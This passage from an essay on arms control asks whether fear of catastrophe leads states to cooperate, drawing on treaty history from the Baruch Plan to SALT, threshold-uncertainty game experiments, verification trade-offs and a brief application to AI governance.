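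But the 82% figure may have misled the treaty's supporters. When Gallup offered a choice between ratifying and defeating the treaty, 59% chose ratification. When it added the option of withdrawing the treaty and considering it later, only 44% chose ratification. Republican support was 50% in the two-way question, compared with 80% in the June poll. Some of the gap may come from differences between the pollsters and their questions, but it is what one would expect if Republican voters had taken cues from their leaders during the fight. On Graham's scale, 82% support should have made the treaty unstoppable, but at 59% it could be defeated.

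It is also unclear whether more public attention would have saved the treaty. In the Pew survey, people who had heard something about the senators' reasons called the rejection a bad thing by 49% to 35%, a smaller margin than the 45% to 21% among those who had not. Gallup, by contrast, found slightly wider support for the treaty among people who had followed the debate. Republican senators would have cared most about Republican voters, who split evenly in the Pew survey, 37% to 37%. More public debate might only have deepened the division between the parties.

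Opponents also had reasons that did not depend on public inattention. The American Institute of Physics relayed a newspaper report that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. Others argued that the United States might need tests to keep its own warheads reliable. Kimball answers that inspectors find almost all defects in warheads without exploding them, and that tests too small to detect would have little military value. Many senators who voted no still wanted the United States to continue its own moratorium on testing, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). They could oppose the binding limit but accept much the same restraint as a policy that a later president could reverse.

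Low public interest seems to explain why rejecting the treaty carried little political risk and why a few organised opponents could control the timing. Their reasons for wanting to reject it had more to do with party conflict and doubts about verification. The case shows how little broad approval can achieve when few people care enough to follow the issue. But the polls measured approval of a treaty rather than fear of nuclear testing, so the case cannot show what a frightened public would have done.

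### Persuading governments without the public

Expert networks that advise several governments, known as epistemic communities, can influence treaty negotiators without involving the public. Peter Haas set out the theory in a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*. Officials who face a technical problem are often unsure what causes it and where their country's interests lie, so they turn to specialists. If the specialists agree, they can influence what each government believes it stands to gain. Their influence lasts longest when they take jobs inside those governments.

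In the same issue, Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons. He argued that a small group of American strategists developed the theory of arms control in the late 1950s and early 1960s, took it into the Kennedy administration and passed it to Soviet counterparts through scientific and diplomatic contacts. No two nuclear-armed states had ever fought a nuclear war, so the group relied on models and imagined crises. Elite fear may have played a part, since strategists who spent years imagining such a war had reason to worry about it, but Adler's explanation does not depend on public fear.

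Dimitrov and his colleagues object that expert networks were just as active on problems that never led to a treaty, and that objection applies here too. The test ban raises another difficulty. Four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories and leading seismologists had supported it. Opponents found prominent former officials of their own, including James Schlesinger, who had been secretary of both defence and energy. Senators who knew little about the subject could then choose which experts to believe. Experts can get governments to negotiate without public help, but a divided expert community may not be enough when a treaty needs a supermajority in a legislature.

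Leaders may also be able to get past a reluctant legislature by making deals with other elites. *The Ratification Premium*, an article on domestic politics and arms control, argues that even presidents with a reputation as doves can do this. Perkovich and Acton accept that nuclear disarmament has remained a concern of elites, but think governments could still reduce their arsenals and strengthen controls on the spread of nuclear weapons.

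### Fear of the weapon and fear of the rival

Perkovich and Acton also doubt that a roused public would help. They quote the historian Lawrence Freedman's view that popular opinion, if aroused, would be as likely to slow disarmament as to speed it up. Opponents could call a government weak for giving up its last weapons, because they could always say that the arrangements for catching cheats should have been stronger.

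The effect of public fear depends largely on what people are afraid of. In one experiment that Smetana and colleagues cite, more than half of Americans preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to a costly ground invasion. In another, vivid descriptions of a nuclear blast's aftermath reduced support for using the bomb. The prospect of losing soldiers seems to make nuclear weapons more attractive, while a clear picture of their effects makes them less so. Neither experiment measured support for a treaty, but a survey of five countries suggests that distrust of a rival also affects how people view treaties. In Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024), almost 90% of respondents approved of a new arms-control deal with China, yet more than a third in every country chose the likelihood of Chinese cheating as the best argument against one.

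Governments under threat often arm themselves. Tobias Risse's doctoral thesis at Aarhus University, *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (2022), gives examples from soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Germany announced a large increase in military spending. Finland and Sweden, both strong advocates of nuclear disarmament, considered joining NATO, and South Koreans again debated whether to build nuclear weapons. The strategist Colin Gray had argued that states that feel threatened by each other refuse to limit their weapons, so arms control is possible only when nobody needs it. He called this the arms control paradox.

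Risse thinks this account is incomplete. A state that buys weapons may still support limits on them, because a treaty also restrains its rival. An external threat makes a state want more weapons to defend itself, but it also makes the state want its enemy to have fewer. Risse argues that these two effects roughly cancel out, so external threats have no general effect on support for arms control. He expects an exception when a weaker state faces a major power, since major powers can shape agreements to suit themselves and remain largely unrestricted. Two major powers can balance each other's influence over the terms. Risse also argues that civil war makes governments more supportive of limits on conventional weapons, because scarcer arms can make the fighting shorter and less deadly.

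To test these claims, Risse coded 1,178 arms-control resolutions that the United Nations General Assembly adopted after the Cold War and measured support by how states voted. The votes cover many more states and years than a handful of case studies could. But a government gives up much less by voting for a General Assembly resolution than by accepting a binding limit on its own arsenal, and its vote reflects its own position rather than the mood of its citizens. Risse's argument applies most directly to elite fear. If he is right, leaders who feel threatened by a rival may still accept arms control, provided that the agreement would restrain the rival as much as it restrains them.

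## When does fear of a shared disaster make cooperation worthwhile for states?

A government that fears a dangerous technology still has to decide whether a treaty would leave it better off than acting alone. The answer depends partly on what it expects other governments to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices, and two of its simplest games describe much of the problem.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet they all end up worse off than if everybody had cooperated. Two rivals deciding whether to build an expensive new missile may be in this position. Each wants the missile for protection if the other side builds one, and for the advantage if it doesn't. So both build, and they end up poorer with neither ahead. They could promise each other not to build, but each would gain by breaking the promise.

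In a coordination game, each player wants to cooperate as long as enough others do. For example, two people can lift a boat that neither could lift alone. Neither has any reason to let go halfway, but neither will start lifting without expecting the other to help. Talking usually gives them that confidence.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. The missile example has one equilibrium, in which both sides build, while the boat example has two, one in which both players lift and one in which neither does.

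Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, thinks that a looming catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, imagines countries that all know exactly how much pollution would trigger a disaster. If the disaster would be far worse than the effort of avoiding it, no country wants to be the one that triggers it. A treaty then only has to set each country's pollution limit because, in Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

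### Paying to avoid a known disaster

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1.00 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. The instructions did not mention climate change.

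Without a disaster, these prices create a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs €0.10 and brings the group €0.50, but only €0.05 of that goes to the buyer. If everyone bought ten cheap chips, each player would pay €1.00, receive €5.00 and gain €4.00. A player who bought none while the others each bought ten would gain €4.50. The expensive chips lose money even for the group, which gets back only half of what they cost.

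Barrett and Dannenberg then added a disaster that took €15 from every player unless the group bought at least 150 chips. To reach 150, each player had to buy 15 chips: ten cheap ones for €1.00 in total and five expensive ones that together cost €5.00.

| What the players do | Chips bought by the group | Player pays | Player receives | Disaster | Player's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys 15 | 150 | €6.00 | €7.50 | None | +€1.50 |
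| The player buys none, the others buy 15 each | 135 | €0 | €6.75 | −€15.00 | −€8.25 |
| Nobody buys any | 0 | €0 | €0 | −€15.00 | −€15.00 |

A player who expects the others to pay therefore loses €9.75 by refusing to pay her own share. Nobody has to punish her, because she suffers from the disaster too. But if she expects the others to buy nothing, she should also buy nothing, since her 20 chips would fall far short of 150. To help players form the right expectations, the experimenters let each of them propose a group target and pledge a number of chips before buying, though neither the proposal nor the pledge was binding.

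### When nobody knows where the disaster begins

In other groups, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Players learned it from a computerised spinning wheel after they had contributed their chips. The average threshold was still 150, but the incentives were very different.

Each chip between 100 and 200 now reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. One per cent of a €15 loss is €0.15, and the chip also pays its usual €0.05, so it is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2.00 to the group of ten. Because even an expensive chip costs only €1.00, the group should buy all 200 and remove the risk. Each player would then pay €11.00 and get €10.00 back, a net cost of €1.00 to avoid a €15 loss.

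No selfish player will do this. There are only 100 cheap chips, so any total above 100 includes expensive ones, and a player who bought one fewer of those would save €1.00 and lose only €0.20 in benefits. At a total of 100 or fewer, disaster is certain and each chip is worth only €0.05 to its buyer, which is less than even a cheap chip costs. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for nobody to buy any chips. This problem, not knowing how far an activity can go before disaster follows, is called threshold uncertainty.

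In half the groups, the experimenters also made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. Each version of the game had ten groups.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 groups avoided disaster |
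| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | Disaster certain in 9 groups, 93% likely in the other |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | Disaster certain in 7 groups, 80–91% likely in the others |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster. The other two failed because one player in each bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, disaster was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four, which also met disaster when the wheel was spun.

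Players who didn't know the threshold made higher proposals and pledges than those who did, but then bought about half as many chips. They told the experimenters they had made their proposals partly to encourage others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg see a similar pattern in climate negotiations, where governments agreed on a goal and then pledged too little to meet it. An ambitious declaration may therefore be weak evidence that states are ready to accept a binding limit.

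Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, because even with a loss of only €10, a player who bought nothing while the others paid would lose €3.25 overall instead of gaining €1.50. States may not need to agree on how bad a disaster would be, as long as they all think it bad enough to make cooperation worthwhile and know what would trigger it.

### How much certainty, and how much fear?

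The threshold doesn't have to be known exactly. If it lies somewhere between 145 and 155 chips, each chip in that range reduces the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer, more than it costs. If it lies between 140 and 160, a chip is worth only €0.80. Cooperation is stable as long as the range is no wider than

loss ÷ (price of an expensive chip − its direct return) = 15 ÷ (1.00 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips.

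Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested both ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With the narrower range, four of ten groups eliminated the risk of disaster, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With the wider range, no group avoided disaster.

The same formula suggests that if the loss were €95 instead of €15, cooperation would be stable even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, because each chip would return the full €1.00 it costs the buyer. So fear can make up for uncertainty about the threshold if it leads governments to treat a disaster as a much heavier loss. But the loss in this example has to be more than six times as large, and psychic numbing makes it doubtful that people's feelings would increase that much. The experimenters did not test a loss of that size.

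Barrett concludes that fear of a catastrophe with an unknown threshold makes cooperation more urgent but no more likely. The experiments are a little more encouraging. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared groups that faced no disaster, an unknown threshold or a known one. Groups facing no disaster bought 49 chips on average, those with an unknown threshold bought 77, and those with a known threshold bought 151. The prospect of disaster thus raised contributions by more than half even when the threshold was unknown. In the terms used earlier, fear was helpful but not sufficient, because in nine of ten groups the extra contributions did nothing to reduce the chance of disaster.

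People also have to believe that the disaster is likely. Manfred Milinski, a biologist, and his colleagues designed a game in 2008 to study this. Barrett describes a version in which six players each had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. They weren't allowed to talk. If the fund fell short of €120, each player had a 90% chance of losing all her remaining money. A player who paid €2 every round in a successful group kept €20, while one in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4. Even so, only five of the ten groups succeeded. Barrett thinks the others failed because the players couldn't communicate.

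Milinski and his colleagues also varied the probability of the loss. If players think it is 50%, a group that pays nothing can expect to keep €20 each, the same as if it had paid. At any lower probability, the group would keep more on average by not paying. Officials who think a disaster unlikely may therefore refuse to pay for prevention even if they agree that it would be terrible. This is one reason why believing that the danger is real and near can matter more than being alarmed about how bad it would be.

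### Warnings before the disaster

A warning could help by showing players more precisely where the threshold is. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people at an Australian university played a game much like Milinski's, but could make proposals and pledges. Some groups knew they had to raise $120. The others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

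| What groups knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no effect, while the precise one significantly increased contributions. But with only ten groups of each kind, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. Most groups aimed for the middle of the new range instead of the safe end. An extra $2 from each player would have raised the total from $120 to $132 and removed the risk, but only two of the ten groups with the precise warning raised that much.

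Threshold uncertainty harmed cooperation less here than in the poker-chip game. Repeated rounds may have helped, since players could see what others were giving and respond. The range of possible thresholds also began at zero, so every dollar given reduced the risk of disaster, whereas the first 100 chips did not.

A warning may also reveal that disaster is closer than everyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 online participants in groups of five. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They responded by giving much more. All groups with the more precise warning reached 100 tokens, the original average threshold, compared with 80% of groups that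 had no warning.

Far fewer groups reached 150, the new average. The shares were 28% after the vaguer warning and 36% after the precise one, neither significantly higher than the 28% among groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. Even when groups knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150, only 64% reached it, because they had to give up three-quarters of their money instead of half. A known disaster is therefore a weaker motive when avoiding it is expensive, as Barrett had predicted. Hurlstone and colleagues add that scientists may be able to locate a real threshold this precisely only when it is too close to avoid.

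Smaller losses along the way did not help either. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti ran the €120 game in pounds with 540 students. In some groups, players lost money every second round if the group was behind schedule. The penalty either stayed at £1 or rose from £1 to £16. Contributions increased before some of these deadlines but then fell again. These groups reached the final target about as often as groups that faced no penalties. About a third of the players gave less than their fair share overall, and those who gave little in the first round tended to keep giving little.

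The students knew from the start that missing the final target carried a 90% chance of losing everything, so the smaller losses taught them nothing new about the danger. Milinski and Innocenti therefore did not test whether a warning shot can bring states together by persuading people who had doubted the danger.

### What the games leave out

Most of the players were students, and they had tens of euros, pounds or dollars at stake. Each "country" in these games is one person, so no player needs a legislature to ratify an agreement. The players in a group are equally rich, face the same penalty, and can see afterwards what everyone gave. Real states differ in wealth and exposure to harm, and can hide what they are doing.

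Players can also cooperate without feeling afraid, as long as they expect a loss and know what would prevent it. A cabinet could be in the same position after reading a convincing secret briefing, even if its citizens were worried about something else. These experiments are therefore evidence about how decision-makers' beliefs affect cooperation. In this model, public fear matters only if it changes those beliefs or gives leaders more to lose by ignoring the danger.

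The most important limit is that the danger comes from nature. A natural threshold cannot exploit a player who cooperates, and no player gains from another's loss. Barrett's other examples, which include space debris, drug-resistant disease and the collapse of fish stocks, are similar. When the natural danger does not deter states, Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that states add penalties of their own, such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty.

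### When the danger is a rival

Arms races look like prisoner's dilemmas, and the usual explanation for why states don't end them is that they fear cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete. A state can show it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect. If it allows enough access, the rival will detect any cheating in time to respond and doesn't need to trust it. Fear of cheating alone therefore doesn't explain why states so often refuse inspections.

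Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control involves a trade-off between transparency and security. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a dangerous military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both requirements.

A simplified version of their calculation, with invented numbers, shows why inspection is often needed. Suppose that secretly arming for one period costs a state 2 units and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 100 units more to it than being caught. The temptation to cheat is then 0.10 × 100 − 2 = 8. If the cheating is discovered, the state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 30. Success would reveal the cheating, and if the attempt fails, the rival's spies and satellites have a 10% chance of noticing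 it. The total chance of exposure is therefore 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%, and the expected penalty is 0.19 × 30 = 5.7. Because this is less than 8, the state will cheat without inspection.

If inspectors raised the chance of noticing a failed attempt to 40%, the expected penalty would be 13.8 and the state would comply. But the state will not let inspectors in if they would also learn enough to make attacking it worthwhile.

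Fear of a shared disaster could change this calculation. Suppose both governments came to believe that an arms race might destroy them both, and this doubled the benefits of the agreement to 60 while leaving everything else the same. With spies and satellites alone, the expected penalty for cheating would be 0.19 × 60 = 11.4, enough to deter it. Fear of the rival is less helpful because it gives each side reason to demand closer inspection of the other and to worry more about what inspectors would learn about its own activities.

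Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had nothing to hide, by their account. It still obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

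Between the world wars, France would not accept general arms limits without inspections, because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted inspections because they might expose its weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the construction of large warships, which states could check through spying. Coe and Vaynman report that the Cold War superpowers also mostly limited arms that each could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections only when the inspections would reveal little else.

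They also argue that domestic politics hinders arms control only because the trade-off is usually severe. Hawkish legislators object to weak verification, and governments cannot offer stronger verification without making themselves more vulnerable. This fits the doubts about verification in the Senate's 1999 debate on the test ban treaty, but not the party conflict that also helped defeat it.

Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. Her 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. If so, the timing of an agreement may depend more on political upheaval than on fear of the weapon.

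### Which model fits AI?

Whether AI poses a shared disaster depends on which danger governments have in mind. If they fear losing control of a system that would harm everyone, whoever built it, they face a disaster like the one in Barrett's games. But nobody knows how capable a system would have to be for this to happen. Governments also disagree about whether it would happen at all, whereas the Magdeburg students knew that they faced a disaster. This danger therefore resembles the poker-chip game with an unknown threshold, in which players made generous pledges and broke them.

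AI may also be harder than that game. In the game, when one player contributes too little, the others can sometimes make up the difference, as many of Milinski and Innocenti's students did. But if one developer can build an uncontrollable system, the others cannot make up for it by holding back. An agreement would then have to include every state capable of building one.

Extreme fear could make a treaty less important for some decisions. Barrett notes that if a potential loss were so great that any reduction in risk justified any sacrifice, each country would act without waiting for the others. Similarly, a government convinced that its own next AI system would kill its citizens should stop building it whatever its rivals did, though it would still want a treaty to stop them.

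If governments mainly fear that another country will use AI to dominate them, Coe and Vaynman's model fits better. Developing AI further then offers an advantage as well as a danger, and one side may see victory in an outcome the other considers a disaster. Inspection could be especially difficult. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China could not accept checks that exposed the weights of its AI models, and the United States might well feel the same about its own.

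Cooperation is also harder when a technology has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, so states that want to limit a weapon may also have to restrict something valuable. An inspector checking which AI models a data centre was training might see commercial secrets and military work on the same machines.

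Leaders can have both fears at once, and the balance between them may matter more than the total. Evidence that narrowed down the point at which control would fail could make AI more like the game that players usually won. A way of checking compliance that revealed little else, as counting warships under construction once did, could have the same effect. Outsiders might also be able to count large data centres, but this would show how much computing power a country had, not what it was using it for.

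## Did fear of nuclear weapons produce the nuclear treaties?

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a danger that frightened governments into cooperating. Pollsters began asking Americans about the bomb in August 1945, the month the United States bombed Hiroshima, and leaders' letters and diaries record some of their thinking. Public fear also rose and fell several times, so researchers can check whether treaties followed the rises. However, most of the polls are American, and nobody could freely poll Soviet citizens during the Cold War, so the evidence is much better for the American side of each negotiation than for the Soviet side.

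### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

A few scientists and officials worried about the bomb before it existed. Graham counts five failed attempts before Hiroshima to get the American government to consider international control of atomic energy. The first came in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on fission. Niels Bohr later argued for international control in person to Roosevelt and Churchill, and Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, raised it with Roosevelt and then Truman.

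In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Truman told Congress that he would open talks with Britain and Canada. Most of his cabinet and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed international control. Graham credits the decision to pressure from the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and to American public opinion, citing polls in which more than 70% wanted negotiations. Those polls date from December 1945 and later, so they cannot explain Truman's first step, but they may have helped keep him committed to it. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, opposed control at first but later supported it, and Graham thinks confidential polls reinforced the change. Byrnes ordered one of them himself and had the results within a day.

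The scientists who had built the bomb then tried to frighten the public into supporting control. They formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, lobbied Congress and wrote for popular magazines. In "I'm a Frightened Man", an article in the January 1946 Collier's, the chemist Harold Urey told readers that he meant to frighten them too. *One World or None*, a book of essays published two months later, described what a single bomb would do to New York.

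The American proposal grew out of a government report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. They wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made the terms harder by adding punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

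Early in 1946, a majority of Americans supported international control of nuclear weapons even if the United States had to stop making bombs and destroy those it had, and 77% thought an international body should be able to punish people who tried to make them. But in every poll from August 1945 to October 1946, large majorities opposed sharing the atomic "secret" with any other country or with the UN. The share who expected the Soviet Union to cooperate with the United States fell from almost half during the war to little more than a third in 1946, and then to just over a fifth.

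According to Graham, opponents of control understood these attitudes better than the scientists did and made the secret the centre of the debate. Baruch did not expect the Soviet Union to agree. He told a colleague that the talks had to continue "until the people generally come to the opinion we have".

This episode is the strongest evidence that public fear is not sufficient for a binding limit. Two cities lay in ruins, the bomb's makers were touring the country with warnings, and most Americans expected other countries to have the weapon within five years, yet no binding limit followed. The fear may still have been too weak, since the polls show that people believed in the danger but not that they worried much about it, and only the United States had the bomb at the time. But even after the danger came closer in 1950, there was no treaty for another 13 years. Early that year, 49% of Americans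 wanted another attempt at an agreement with Russia before the United States tried to make a hydrogen bomb. After Truman announced that he would go ahead with it, 69% wanted an attempt to control both kinds of bomb. The two poll questions differed, so the rise is only approximate.

Soviet interests explain the Baruch Plan's failure better than American opinion does. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and the plan would have required him to open his country to inspection and stop trying to build one while the Americans still had theirs. Greater fear among Americans could have changed only what their own government was willing to accept.

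Fear may even have helped the case for building more nuclear weapons. Paul Boyer, a historian of American culture in the early atomic age, argued that the scientists' warnings left people anxious and ready to listen to those who wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. After the Soviet test of 1949, according to Graham, American officials expected public hysteria, which never came. He considers this mistaken expectation a major reason they decided to build many more atomic bombs and develop the hydrogen bomb.

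### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the boat's crew died that September. People now had a reason to fear nuclear weapons even in peacetime.

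Fallout from nuclear tests contaminated food. Strontium-90 fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and built up in children's bones and teeth, because the body treats it much like calcium. A survey of baby teeth in St Louis showed parents there that it was building up in local children. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing soon after the Bravo test. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition signed by thousands of scientists. Campaigns such as SANE in the United States and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain organised marches and advertisements.

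Americans nevertheless went on supporting the tests. In April 1954, with the Lucky Dragon still in the news, 71% wanted hydrogen bomb tests to go ahead. Across all the polls that Graham collected from 1946 to 1963, an average of 60% supported continued testing and 28% opposed it. Many of the same people wanted a treaty to stop testing on both sides. Earlier scholars had combined questions about continued testing with questions about a treaty, and concluded that the public kept changing its mind. When Graham separated them, he found fairly stable support for stopping only if the other side stopped too.

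Graham concludes from this evidence that fear of fallout played only a limited role in the treaty. He puts more weight on public support for a mutual ban, which helped Eisenhower overrule his military and atomic energy advisers and pursue negotiations. He also thinks the campaigners misjudged the public by pressing for a moratorium, which few people supported, and so obscured the broad support for a treaty. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Almost all Americans then favoured resuming too, and Kennedy restarted American tests.

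The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protest far more credit. His three-volume *The Struggle Against the Bomb* draws on government archives and the papers of peace groups, and it shows officials repeatedly complaining about what the public would not tolerate. Wittner quotes Eisenhower telling advisers in 1958 that world opinion was more powerful than thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later said that Pauling, SANE and Women Strike for Peace deserved much of the credit for moving Kennedy towards a treaty. SANE's co-founder, Norman Cousins, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in the months before the treaty.

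Some of Wittner's evidence comes from what officials wrote at the time, which is stronger evidence than the credit they gave years later. His evidence is also compatible with most of Graham's, because Eisenhower was talking about *world* opinion, while Graham studied Americans. A president could have his own voters' support for testing and still worry about how it affected opinion in Japan, India or Britain, where Washington wanted friends. Wittner's argument is weaker if it means that American citizens demanded an end to the tests, since most of them did not for most of the period.

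The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the leaders themselves. At its height, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they were pulling on the ends of a rope with "the knot of war" in it, and that the knot might soon be too tight to undo. Both men had learned how easily they could lose control of events. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline, and Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Negotiators completed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks that July, and the Senate later approved it by 80 votes to 19.

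The main rival explanation is verification. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so a complete ban would have needed inspectors. Early in 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, under water or in space from outside the other's territory, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman would expect rivals to reach this sort of agreement. The superpowers also wanted to make it harder for other countries to develop bombs, and China and France refused to sign the treaty.

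Verification explains what the 1963 treaty covered better than it explains the timing. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered one in 1961. Such a ban was as easy to verify then as in 1963, but Khrushchev rejected both offers. The Cuban missile crisis and an open quarrel between Moscow and Beijing came between the second offer and the treaty. Either could have changed Khrushchev's mind, and the missile crisis had frightened him personally.

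Public fear of fallout probably influenced which limits the leaders chose. The treaty banned the tests that were putting strontium-90 into milk and children's teeth, but left the United States and the Soviet Union free to test underground. Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme to win over the Joint Chiefs and doubtful senators. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and continued to develop new warheads.

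### Treaties after the fear subsided

Much of the public's worry faded once the fallout had gone. Boyer cites polls in which the share of Americans who called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by the mid-1960s. Membership of the test-ban groups shrank, and many of their activists turned to opposing the war in Vietnam. Yet countries agreed to three of the most important binding limits on nuclear weapons in the next decade, when we would expect few if such limits required a frightened public.

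The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 grew out of officials' worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world of 15 to 25 nuclear powers. China tested a bomb in October 1964, and a few months later a committee of senior advisers urged President Johnson to put much more effort into stopping the spread. Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany. The superpowers made progress once the United States dropped its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would have served.

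Ireland, a small neutral state, had been pressing since 1958 for what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it and accepted inspections of their nuclear materials. In return, they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The superpowers gave up little that they wanted to keep, since the treaty mainly restricted others. Countries such as Sweden, which had seriously considered building a bomb, made a real sacrifice, and they did so without a wave of public fear.

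The two agreements that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced in May 1972 did limit the superpowers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side used its own satellites and other equipment to check compliance, so neither had to admit inspectors. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, settled some of the main points with the Soviet ambassador in private, often without telling the official American delegation.

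The argument behind the ABM Treaty was too abstract to make a protest slogan. If one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through, and both would spend a great deal without becoming safer. Worse, a country with a good defence might be tempted to strike first and rely on its interceptors to stop the enemy's remaining missiles. American strategists, including those in Adler's account of arms control, had spent years explaining this to Soviet scientists, many of whom at first found it odd that anyone would want to limit a defence.

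Graham's polls help explain why officials could work so quietly. He estimates that the whole politically active public may take part when an arms-control question concerns war and peace, but less than a tenth of it when the question concerns the details of a negotiation, as most SALT questions did.

The public did play some part. In 1968 and 1969 residents of Seattle, Chicago and the Boston suburbs found out that the army planned to station nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and they objected. Nixon moved the system to remote missile bases, and in August 1969 it survived in the Senate only on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. The protests weakened domestic support for the programme, which made it easier to trade away. Graham counts public opinion among the influences on the ABM and SALT decisions, though his chapter title calls the result a "Pyrrhic victory". But these residents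 were afraid of having nuclear warheads nearby, which is different from a general fear of nuclear war.

Most of the public had long since turned to other worries by the time of the treaties. Someone who thinks public fear is necessary could still argue that the treaties were a delayed result of the Cuban missile crisis, since some of the officials involved had been in government during the crisis and are unlikely to have forgotten it. But that argument relies on fear among officials rather than the public.

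The better objection is that the quiet treaties left room for the arms race to continue. The interim agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile. Their arsenals of strategic warheads grew rapidly through the 1970s. Still, officials working without public pressure reached binding limits on weapons that both sides prized. A frightened public might have demanded more, although the fallout campaign had also ended in a treaty with a very large exception.

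### The freeze movement and the INF Treaty

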